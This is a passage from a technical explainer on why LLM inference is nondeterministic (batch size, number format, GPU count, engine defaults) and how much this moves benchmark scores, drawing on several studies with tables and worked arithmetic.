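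SGLang's mode also covers sampling at temperatures above zero. The engine generates random numbers from a seed sent with each request, so the same request and seed give the same tokens in any batch. Evaluators can therefore repeat a sampled benchmark run exactly on the same setup.

Other groups have measured the slowdown as lost throughput, in tokens per second, which gives smaller percentages for the same delay. Taking 34% longer means losing about 26% of throughput. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that SGLang's deterministic mode lost 24 to 36% when it processed thousands of requests in bulk. They also found that a single request requiring determinism slows every request in its batch. SGLang produced 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 required determinism, because all of them then had to use the slower kernels. Zhao and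 colleagues measured losses of up to 74% for vLLM's own batch-invariant mode on very large models.

Deterministic modes therefore tend to be opt-in. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode is off by default and selects an attention kernel based on the chip unless the user chooses one, so two laboratories can both turn it on and still run different code.

Other methods have less overhead and control the batch instead of the kernels. Gond and colleagues' system generates tokens normally, then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks, where the order of addition is always the same. If a token differs, the system returns to the last match and continues from there. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad every batch to 256 requests with dummy entries so that its size never changes. Their method gave 15 to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits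 benchmark runs, which can keep most of the 256 places occupied, but it was slower than vLLM's mode when a batch had more than 64 places and only one real request.

### Adding more GPUs

The number of GPUs still matters with batch invariance. Large models don't fit on one GPU, so engines commonly divide each layer among several. In some layers, each GPU computes part of a sum, and the GPUs combine their subtotals. One GPU might compute ((a + b) + c) + d, while two GPUs compute (a + b) + (c + d).

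Zhang and colleagues ran models in 12 configurations, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They sampled with a fixed seed, so any difference came from the arithmetic or the scheduling. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different outputs per problem, one for each configuration. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87. With these kernels, changing the batch size did not change the results on one GPU or on two, but the one-GPU results differed from the two-GPU results.

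They solve this by adding the numbers in pairs, always in the same tree. For four numbers, the order is (a + b) + (c + d) whether the work runs on one, two or four GPUs. This reduced the number of distinct outputs per question to one across all 12 configurations. Together with the batch-invariant kernels, it made the model 22 to 63% slower. The researchers repeated the experiment on a second type of GPU, but counted distinct outputs separately for each type.

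### How one BF16 step changes a word

A change in the last bits can change a token only if the two leading candidates have nearly equal probabilities. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the same model answered the same question in two configurations, both using BF16 and greedy decoding. At the same point in the text, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one configuration, and the model wrote "know". In the other, the two were nearly tied, at 46.64% and 46.65%, and the model wrote "have".

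These percentages make it possible to work back to the logits, although the paper does not do so. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, here

ln(49.75 / 43.91) ≈ 0.125.

That is exactly one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32. The other three published tokens make it possible to check whether "know" fell by a step or "have" rose by one. If "know" falls by 0.125 and nothing else changes, all the other probabilities rise slightly:

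| Token | Configuration 1 (published) | Calculated, with the logit of "know" 0.125 lower | Configuration 2 (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.63% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.64% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.38% | 3.39% |
| 'm | 2.47% | 2.62% | 2.63% |
| 've | 0.49% | 0.52% | 0.52% |

The calculated values are within 0.02 points of the published ones. If "have" had risen by 0.125 instead, "need" would have fallen to 3.00%. If the logits lie between 16 and 32, the whole difference between the two configurations at this token is therefore consistent with a change of one BF16 step in a single logit.

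If a change of batch moves every logit by at most ε, it can't overturn a lead of more than 2ε, since the leader falls by at most ε and the runner-up rises by at most ε. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, use this bound to decide which tokens to recompute with deterministic kernels. The largest shift they measured on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was 0.91, which suggests checking every lead below about 1.8. The measured shifts understated the risk, because in their tests they needed a threshold of 4 to catch every flip, which meant checking 18.56% of the tokens.

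In four of the five models Chu and colleagues tested, the replacement token was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of thought before answering), about 12% of the replacements came from outside the top eight.

### Token probabilities on NVIDIA and Huawei chips

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary, even when the chosen token stays the same. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion weights in BF16 on three NVIDIA chips (the A100, RTX A6000 and H200) and on Huawei's Ascend 910, always on a single chip. Each test question shared its batch with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other random questions. They ran each configuration 50 times and compared the ten most likely tokens at each step until any of the texts diverged.

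For about 90% of these probabilities, the range over the 50 runs was below 0.01%. For about 1%, it reached 5%. The range was usually small partly because the count included ten candidates at every step, most of which have probabilities near zero. The variation was substantial for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible near 0 and 1.

The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, so softmax accounts for the difference in how much the probabilities varied. With two candidates, a small shift δ in the gap between their logits changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. For δ = 0.125, this is 3.1 percentage points at p = 0.5 and 0.12 points at p = 0.99.

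The pattern was nearly the same on all four chips, and for versions of one model from 270 million to 12 billion weights. The study measured the spread of results within each chip and did not compare individual values between chips, so it does not show that an Ascend 910 and an A100 would compute the same probability.

Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. The two results may not conflict, because Yuan and colleagues compared runs on different numbers of GPUs at each batch size, while Fu and colleagues compared runs on a single chip. Fu and colleagues also list thread scheduling among the causes of the variation, but their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the other questions in the batch, whose different lengths can change the shape of the computation.

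### Why longer answers diverge more often

Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the answer usually differs too. Gond and colleagues showed this by sending 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, and then again under load with changing batches. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

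Suppose that each token has the same small chance p of flipping. The chance that an answer of n tokens contains at least one flip is then

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each token has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of flipping, an illustrative figure, about 5% of 500-token answers and 63% of 10,000-token answers would diverge. Chu and colleagues measured higher flip rates, from 0.3 to 1.3% of tokens, across five models and three benchmarks. They compared the outputs of batched requests with a deterministic reference and counted only the tokens before the texts diverged.

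| Length of answer | p = 0.01% (illustrative) | p = 0.3% (lowest measured) | p = 1.3% (highest measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1% | 26% | 73% |
| 500 tokens | 5% | 78% | Over 99% |
| 10,000 tokens | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The rate depends heavily on the text. When all 4,096 requests in a run needed deterministic output, Gond and colleagues' system had to go back and correct a token 96 times on everyday conversations. That is about once in 8,000 to 9,000 tokens, close to the illustrative rate. On scientific papers, with prompts averaging 7,000 tokens, it did so 3,351 times, or about once in 240 tokens.

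The chance of a flip also varies from token to token, although the formula assumes it is constant. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens, and eight diverged from the rest at the 103rd. Flips occur where two continuations are almost equally good, so a text with few such places can stay identical for much longer than the table suggests.

Researchers disagree about whether small numerical errors also accumulate as the model generates text. Yuan and colleagues write that they do. Chu and colleagues tested this by tracking the numbers the model stores for each earlier token. Before the first flip, the difference between the batched run and the reference did not measurably grow from one token to the next. At the flip, it jumped by a factor of 12 to 82, depending on the model. On this evidence, long answers diverge because they contain more close calls, and a late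 token is no more likely to flip than an early one.

The design of the model may matter as well. Zhao and colleagues ran the system of Gond and colleagues on three Qwen3 models. The system had to discard 18% of generated tokens with the 8-billion-weight model and 24% with the 32-billion-weight one, but 45% with a 30-billion-weight "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They suggest this may be because a tiny change can send a token through different sub-networks, so that the two runs no longer do the same calculation.

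More precise arithmetic makes flips rarer because it shrinks the shifts while the gaps between candidates stay the same. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-weight reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems in 12 configurations, varying the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. The text diverged on more than 90% of the problems in BF16 but on 2.2% in FP32, where it usually diverged much later in the answer.

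## How far benchmark scores move when hardware, precision or software changes

A model's output text can change without changing its benchmark score. Two answers to a mathematics problem can reach the same number by different steps, and a change of configuration can make one answer correct and another wrong, leaving the total the same. Two controlled studies measured how much the score itself changes. Yuan and colleagues kept one inference engine and varied the hardware, batch size and number format. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) kept the hardware and number format fixed and varied the engine.

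### Four models in twelve configurations

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2025) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Two were reasoning models trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had a limit of 2,048.

The five tests were AIME'24 (30 competition problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The researchers ran each model on each test with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They did this in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

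The main measure is the standard deviation of the 12 scores. The table below gives it for three of the five tests, in percentage points and in the order BF16 / FP16 / FP32.

| Model | AIME'24 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 2.28 / 2.21 / 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 | 2.08 / 1.84 / 0.78 |
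| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 | 1.44 / 0.24 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.44 |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 9% variation in accuracy", comes from the 9.15 in the first row. That is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger. On the A100s alone, the distilled Qwen model's BF16 scores on AIME'24 ranged from 36.7% to 53.3% (11 to 16 correct answers out of 30). In FP32 it got 13 right in every configuration.

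FP32 reduced the spread in almost every case, but FP16 helped much less than its three extra bits of precision over BF16 might suggest. The spread was smaller in FP16 than in BF16 on all five tests for the two ordinary models, but larger in three of the ten cases for the two reasoning models.

The share of answers whose text diverged explains this. In an appendix table, the distilled Qwen model's text on MATH500 differed between at least two configurations on 99.6% of problems in BF16, 86% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32. (The earlier figures of over 90% for BF16 and 2.2% for FP32 come from the paper's main text, which doesn't explain the discrepancy.) FP16 delayed the average point of divergence from token 65 to token 395, but a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, so most of the answer was still to come. After two texts diverge, the size of the original rounding difference has little effect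 on the score.

Even with FP32, the two reasoning models diverged on 24% and 30% of the hard programming tasks. Their scores varied by only about half a point, partly because they solved very few of these tasks in any configuration.

Answer length also varied. For the distilled Qwen model on AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of a problem's answer length across configurations averaged about 9,200 tokens. Yuan and colleagues point out that this variation undermines research on shortening reasoning, where length is the measured result.

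No clear pattern emerged in which hardware setting moved the scores most. On AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of the distilled Qwen model's scores was 3.3 points on two L40S chips and 13.5 on four. On A100s, it was 5.8 on two and 5.1 on four. Each standard deviation comes from only three scores.

### Nine points on thirty questions

Changing the configuration moved the distilled Qwen model's score by nine points, about as much as chance would typically move the score of a model that had a 50% chance of answering each of the 30 questions correctly. By the standard-error formula given earlier, that model's score would have a standard deviation of about 9.1 points.

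Coin tosses give the largest spread possible for a given average score, because a real model is sure of some questions. If question i has a probability p(i) of coming out right, and the questions are independent, the variance of the score is

(1/N²) × [p(1)(1 − p(1)) + … + p(N)(1 − p(N))].

A question that the model always or never solves adds nothing to the variance of the score. If a model always solves 10 of 30 questions, never solves another 10, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest, the standard deviation of its score is √2.5 questions, or 5.3 percentage points.

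This lower figure probably describes the model better. Yuan and colleagues also sampled answers at temperature 0.7 on the A100 configurations and averaged the score over 16 or 64 runs. For the distilled Qwen model, the standard deviation across configurations, averaged over the three number formats, was about 1.2 points for the 16-run averages and 0.55 for the 64-run averages. Multiplying these by √16 and √64 gives rough estimates of 5.0 and 4.4 points for a single run, which may be low if runs in different configurations shared random seeds. Greedy BF16 runs on the same configurations had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so changing the batch size or GPU count under greedy decoding had about the same effect as drawing a new sample.

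The standard deviation of 9.15 points also includes the L40S runs, which varied more, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. The 9.15 estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 12 scores. If the scores are normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval is about 6.5 to 15.5 points. We can't tell from these data whether the L40S produces more variation or its runs differed more by chance.

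If numerical noise behaves like resampling, the spread in scores should shrink as the number of questions grows, and it does. MATH500 has almost 17 times as many questions as AIME'24. At a score of 87% on MATH500, independent draws would give a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points, and Yuan and colleagues measured 1.04 in BF16.

### Averaging over sampled answers

Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise in the same way. These are the standard deviations of the average score on AIME'24 across six A100 configurations, in points:

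| Model | 16 runs: BF16 / FP16 / FP32 | 64 runs: BF16 / FP16 / FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.72 / 0.83 / 1.18 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.51 / 1.88 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.85 / 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 / 0.25 / 0 | 0.18 / 0.14 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 / 0.23 / 0.78 | 0.42 / 0.29 / 0.13 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that low precision adds variance beyond the intended randomness of sampling, so researchers who use BF16 may need substantially more runs. The MATH500 results and the Qwen2.5 row support this. The first row doesn't, because FP32 had the largest spread of the three formats over 64 runs, which the researchers attribute to the small number of questions. With long sampled answers, the choice of number format seems to matter less than the number of runs.

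Sampling also makes it possible to check whether lower precision makes the model worse. Over 64 runs, the distilled Qwen model averaged 54.4% in FP32, 54.5% in FP16 and 54.9% in BF16. The choice of format affected how repeatable a single score was, but had no visible effect on the average.

A score that repeats exactly can still be unrepresentative. In FP32 with greedy decoding, the same model scored 43.3% in all 12 configurations, about 11 points below its sampled average. Greedy decoding follows a single path through each problem, and Pape and colleagues note that it can make this particular model repeat itself. FP32 ensures that other laboratories get 43.3% too, but that figure is a poor guide to how well the model does with sampling, which is how people usually run it.

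### What FP32 buys and what it costs

Running a model entirely in FP32 takes twice the memory of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore proposed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. All the arithmetic is in FP32, and memory use is 34% lower than in full FP32. On AIME'24, LayerCast and full FP32 both scored 43.3% in all six A100 configurations. On MATH500, scores ranged from 85.4% to 88.6% with BF16, from 86.6% to 87.0% with FP32, and from 86.6% to 86.8% with LayerCast.

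Two groups have since retested LayerCast on more hardware. One of them, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models of 3 to 8 billion weights on four benchmarks, using a single A100, L40S or H100 at a time. In BF16, the output text differed between at least two of the chips on 31% to 100% of the problems in a benchmark. With LayerCast, the text was identical across chips in seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and differed on at most 0.51% of the problems in the other five.

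The remaining differences arise because NVIDIA's library still adds FP32 numbers in a different order on each chip. Cooper and colleagues found that changing the chip shifted the gap between the two leading logits by a median of 0.063 in BF16 and about 0.00002 to 0.00004 with LayerCast. They also found that the share of tokens with a gap below a small value x is nearly proportional to x. A tenfold increase in precision therefore gives about a tenth as many token flips, but no finite precision guarantees that none will occur.

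Their own method instead adds numbers in a fixed order that depends only on the size of the matrices. It uses FP32 fused multiply-adds, which follow the IEEE 754 standard, and avoids the tensor cores, whose internal arithmetic differs between chips. The matrix products were then bit-identical on all three chips. Attention still used the standard kernels, and one of the 381,426 tokens that one model generated on one benchmark changed, but the final answer stayed the same. The method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

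LayerCast's cost in speed is much higher than the factor of two that Yuan and colleagues give for FP32. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, timed Qwen3-14B on 1,024 real user conversations. The table shows milliseconds per output token:

| Arithmetic | NVIDIA A100 | NVIDIA H100 | AMD MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 108 | 42 | 55 |
| TF32, with LayerCast | 259 | 115 | 128 |
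| FP32, with LayerCast | 1,332 | 547 | 243 |
| HEAL (16-bit circuits, with error correction) | 236 | 92 | 117 |

FP32 was 4.4 times slower than BF16 on AMD's chip and 13 times slower on the H100. The H100's tensor cores take 16-bit inputs and run BF16 nearly 15 times as fast as the chip runs FP32. The researchers' own method, HEAL, splits each FP32 input into two FP16 numbers, one for the leading digits and one for the rest, and sends both through the fast 16-bit circuits.

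Zhu and colleagues also counted how often the final answer changed on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions, using the H100's FP32 answers as the reference. Averaged over the three chips, 8 to 17% of BF16 answers differed from the reference, depending on the model. The share was 4 to 6% in FP16, 2 to 4% in TF32, at most 0.01% in FP32 and at most 0.10% with HEAL. The BF16 figure combines the effects of changing the format and changing the chip, while the FP32 figure is a direct comparison between chips, including one from AMD.

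TF32 is an NVIDIA format that rounds FP32 inputs to 11 bits of precision, the same as FP16, so that the tensor cores can process them. Both groups found that Triton, which compiles many attention kernels, uses TF32 by default even when the rest of the program runs in FP32, and the usual PyTorch setting doesn't turn it off. An evaluation labelled "FP32" may therefore have run partly at 11 bits.

Zhu and colleagues read the instructions that a GPU runs to find the source of the error. Most kernels already do their internal arithmetic in FP32, and the larger error comes from rounding each kernel's result to 16 bits when it is written to memory. The x87 similarly rounded values when it stored a register to memory. To test this explanation, the researchers ran everything in FP32 but cut each kernel's result to a chosen number of significand bits. Fewer answers changed as they kept more bits.

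Rounding to BF16 cannot by itself make results differ between chips, because every chip follows the same rounding rule. Two chips that compute identical FP32 totals also store identical BF16 numbers. The difference has to begin inside the kernel, with the order of addition or the width of the accumulator, and rounding can then magnify it. For example, totals of 20.06249 and 20.06251 differ by 0.00002, but BF16 stores them as 20 and 20.125.

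### Five engines on one GPU

Pape and colleagues kept the arithmetic settings as constant as they could and changed the software. They compared five inference engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with a reference, Hugging Face's `transformers` library. All six ran on an NVIDIA H100 in FP16 with greedy decoding and one request at a time, so that batching couldn't affect the results. They also built the full prompt text themselves and gave every engine the same text.

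They used five open models of 4 to 30 billion weights and four benchmarks: GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (198 science questions), LiveCodeBench, and SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. They ran each combination with 12 random seeds and averaged the scores. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest of the six average scores, in points:

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | SimpleQA Verified |
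|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 3.19 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 5.14 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 5.71 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 5.71 | 1.37 |

If six engines each drew their answers independently, the gap between the best and worst scores would average about 2.5 standard errors. For the distilled Qwen model, that is about 8.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 2.9 on GSM8K. Its actual gap of 8.59 points on GPQA Diamond is about what independent draws would give, but its 16.60-point gap on GSM8K is far too large. Llama's 10.24-point gap on GSM8K is also too large, and both GSM8K gaps have other causes.

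Scores varied much more between engines than between seeds on the same engine. On the three benchmarks other than SimpleQA, each model got the same score for all 12 seeds on SGLang and on Ollama. Scores on vLLM and LMDeploy varied between seeds mainly for the 30-billion-weight models, where vLLM's standard deviation on GPQA Diamond reached 2.6 points. Someone who reruns a test on the same engine may therefore get an identical score each time and assume it is a property of the model, although another engine would give a different score just as consistently.

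The engines also differed more on individual questions than in their overall scores. With the distilled Qwen model on GSM8K, Ollama's answers differed from the reference on more than 360 questions (27%).

These shifts rarely changed the ranking of the models, because most of their scores were far apart. The ranking matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was GPQA Diamond on LMDeploy. In the reference, Qwen3 4B scored 35.9% and the distilled Qwen model scored 33.3%. On LMDeploy, they scored 35.4% and 35.9%, so Qwen3 4B went from five questions ahead to one question behind.

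### Software defaults against numerical drift

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues switched off one feature at a time for three of the models, on GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. The largest effects came from features unrelated to arithmetic.

One was an extra start token, a marker that many models expect at the beginning of every text. The prompts for Llama and the distilled Qwen model already contained it, but Ollama added another, even in the mode meant to pass a prompt through unchanged. LMDeploy did the same for the distilled Qwen model.

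The other was a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Ollama applies a penalty of 1.1 by default. The software usually divides a positive logit by the penalty, so a logit of 20 falls to 18.2. That drop is more than 100 times the spacing between FP16 numbers of that size. Mathematical reasoning has to repeat the same numbers and symbols, so the penalty harms it more than it harms ordinary prose.

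| Engine and model, on GSM8K | Original score | Without the extra start token | Without the repetition penalty | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.30 | 82.64 | 75.97 | 84.23 |
| Ollama, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.87 | 69.22 | 73.54 | 78.47 |
| LMDeploy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.54 | 78.24 | Not applicable | 78.47 |

For Llama on Ollama, the two separate gains add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly its gap from the reference. For the distilled Qwen model they add up to 19.0 points, more than its 16.6-point gap, so the two effects must overlap. On that model, the reference, llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM, which have neither default, all scored between 78.24% and 78.47% on GSM8K, a difference of three questions out of 1,319.

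Neither default reduced Qwen3 4B's scores. Its prompts use no start token, and removing the penalty left both of its scores unchanged.

The remaining causes are numerical or close to it:

- Prefix caching saves the computed state of a prompt's opening so that later requests can reuse it. The engine then processes the prompt in pieces, which changes the order of addition.
- CUDA graphs are recorded sequences of GPU instructions that an engine replays to save time.
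- Tie-breaking matters when two tokens have the same FP16 logit. PyTorch takes the one that comes first in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy searches for the maximum in parallel and may take either.

On GPQA Diamond, where one question is worth 0.51 points, changing these features had the following effects, in points:

| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
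| Prefix caching off, Ollama | +1.01 | +3.54 | −1.01 |
| Prefix caching off, llama.cpp | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Prefix caching off, SGLang | +0.51 | −0.50 | +1.01 |
| Prefix caching off, vLLM | 0 | +0.50 | +0.04 |
| CUDA graphs off, SGLang | +1.52 | 0 | 0 |
| CUDA graphs off, vLLM | −0.51 | −1.52 | +1.05 |
| PyTorch's tie-breaking rule, LMDeploy | 0 | −3.54 | −0.50 |

No change consistently raised or lowered scores. The two largest shifts were 3.54 points each, or seven of the 198 questions. The standard error of a 33% score on that many questions is 3.35 points, so sampling the answers again could produce shifts this large. The engines' scores on GSM8K were close, which shows that most such shifts cancel out on a test with many questions.

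Pape and colleagues describe LMDeploy's tie-breaking as a race between parallel threads with an arbitrary winner. But LMDeploy gave the distilled Qwen model the same GPQA score for all 12 seeds, so the race seems to have ended the same way nearly every time on this hardware.

The researchers also note that llama.cpp and Ollama keep the running totals of matrix products in FP32, which adds rounding differences compared with computing purely in FP16. Of the numerical differences they list, this is the closest to the x87 case, but they didn't test it on its own. If the wider totals improved the answers, llama.cpp should do better than the others, but it had the highest score of the six in only one of 20 combinations and ranked fifth on average.

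Repeating the GSM8K test on NVIDIA's L40, a GPU of a different generation, gave similar gaps of 17.2 points for the distilled Qwen model and 11.5 for Llama. Changing the GPU moved each engine's score by less than one point, so on this benchmark a hidden software default affected scores more than ten times as much as a change of chip. The gaps also remained at temperature 0.7.

A default prompt setting can be mistaken for a hardware effect. Llama 3.2's standard prompt includes the current date, so when Cooper and colleagues ran tests that continued past midnight, some chips received a different prompt from others. In one case, GPUs that otherwise agreed on every problem differed on up to 37.6% of them. The researchers fixed the date in all their reported experiments.

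### Larger models, other chips and hosted services

Both studies used small and medium-sized open models on NVIDIA chips. Yuan and colleagues say their work does not cover models above 70 billion weights or other accelerators, and Pape and colleagues say their results apply to models of 4 to 30 billion weights.

Evidence from 2026 shows no clear trend with model size up to 32 billion weights. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, BF16 changed 9.7% of answers for Qwen3-8B, 8.0% for the 14-billion-weight version and 9.2% for the 32-billion-weight version. Changing 9% of individual answers, or about 400 of the 4,500 questions, may have only a small effect on the total score. If gains and losses were equally likely, the net change would usually be about 20 questions, or less than half a percentage point.

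Their AMD results are the best evidence from non-NVIDIA hardware, since the total error in each format was about the same on all three chips. Fu and colleagues included Huawei's Ascend 910 but measured only token probabilities, so that chip's effect on benchmark scores remains unknown.

Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another, may respond differently. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing the number format gave scores with a standard deviation of only 0.06 points, and two formats disagreed on 0.9% of questions on average. Changing the number of GPUs had a similarly small effect. Changing the guidance scale, a setting of the diffusion process, gave a standard deviation of about 4 points.

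*Token Arena* (2026) provides some evidence on larger models. It compared 19 hosted services that run gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on their own machines and sell access to it. Their scores on AIME 2025, another 30-question competition test, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points, though the caption to these results gives it as 12.5. *Token Arena* attributes the gap to cheaper "Turbo" versions that run in FP8.

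A difference like this arises because the service stores numbers in a narrower format to save money, not because two chips give different results in the same format. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that services can also differ in other ways: providers that list the same number of models can offer different variants and different limits on text length. A limit that cuts off long reasoning would lower a score without any change in the arithmetic. Comparing services therefore shows how much a user's results can vary, but not how much of that variation comes from the arithmetic.

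### Tests of agents

Agents work through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the output, so a single changed token can change the steps that follow. A common benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in software projects. The agent proposes a fix for each fault, and the fix counts as working if it passes the project's own tests.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran this benchmark ten times for each combination of model, agent program and temperature. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation. For one agent based on Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 points at temperature 0.6 to 1.2 at zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a later guide that draws on 60,000 attempts at these tasks, reports a standard deviation above 1.5 points at temperature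 zero. The percentage of heads in 500 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and ten such percentages would typically span about 7 points.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, includes two setups that used the same model at temperature zero and differed only in the help the agent received after a failed first attempt. The results of the first attempts should therefore have been identical, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. With a second model, 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%) switched. In the worst case, the pass rate on a single project fell from 60% to 25%. If switches were equally likely in either direction, 113 of them would typically shift the overall score by about one point.

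These experiments repeat a whole procedure, so they can't isolate the effect of the arithmetic. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* attributes the variation at temperature zero to floating-point precision, parallel execution and batching, but an agent's result can also depend on how long a command takes or whether a download succeeds.

Whatever causes scores to vary, the standard error of their average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

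## What should be reported with a benchmark score

Readers learn little from repeated runs if the evaluator doesn't say how the model ran. A score of 70.2% on GPQA Diamond could come from one H100 running vLLM in BF16, or from a hosted service that will switch next month to a number format that costs less to run. How much an evaluator has to report depends on what other people will try to reproduce.

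### Four levels of reproducing a result

People use "reproduce" for at least four different things:

1. Identical bits: every logit in the second run equals the corresponding logit in the first, down to the last digit.
2. Identical text: every answer contains the same tokens, although the logits behind them may differ slightly.
3. The same score within a stated tolerance: the two scores differ by at most τ points, and the evaluator fixed τ before the second run.
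4. The same ranking: the models come out in the same order, whatever their scores.

Runs that match bit for bit produce identical text, and therefore the same score if the marking program hasn't changed. Reproducing every score to within a tolerance τ doesn't guarantee the same ranking. Leads of more than 2τ are preserved, but smaller ones can reverse. The ranking can also stay the same after large shifts in the scores if they affect all the models alike.

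Identical bits are the hardest to get. Both runs need the same model of chip, the same number of GPUs, the same library versions and the same kernels, and either the same batches or batch-invariant kernels. vLLM and SGLang both build on PyTorch, and PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee matching results across releases, platforms or even individual commits (saved changes to the code). The setting `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms` makes PyTorch use deterministic algorithms or stop with an error, but it applies only to one release on one platform.

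Two laboratories with the same chip and the same PyTorch release can still get different bits from attention, because PyTorch chooses between four attention kernels while the program runs. All four are deterministic when a model generates text, but they add numbers in different orders, so their results may differ even for the same inputs in the same format. One of them also keeps its totals in FP32 when the inputs are FP16 or BF16, unless the programmer switches this off.

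Two runs can produce identical text despite small numerical differences, as long as none of them changes which token ranks first. Running in FP32 on different NVIDIA chips comes close to producing identical text. Sampled answers also need the same random numbers. Reproducing a score within a tolerance requires the same prompts, decoding settings and marking rules, and enough questions for most gains and losses to cancel, but the chip and the text can differ.

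A published score needs the third level, because most readers will run the model on other hardware and a promise of identical text would no longer hold after the next software update. A leaderboard also needs the fourth, because its readers mainly look at how the models rank.

In an audit, an outsider checks that a developer got a score in the way the developer describes. For this, a rerun on the recorded configuration must produce identical text. A matching score alone is weak evidence, because many different sets of 139 correct answers give 70.2% on a 198-question test. The auditor can also mark the saved answers again without a GPU.

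Debugging requires bit-identical results, because an engineer who changes one line of code and sees a logit change can attribute the difference to that line only if nothing else changes the logits. PyTorch recommends determinism for debugging and for regression testing (rerunning old tests after a change). Benchmark scores are not sensitive enough for this work. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the faults that its users were noticing.

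### What papers report now

Pape and colleagues checked how often researchers document the software behind their results. They collected more than 35,000 papers accepted at five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model to find the 9,018 in which the researchers had run open text-generation models themselves, and checked random samples of its classifications by hand.

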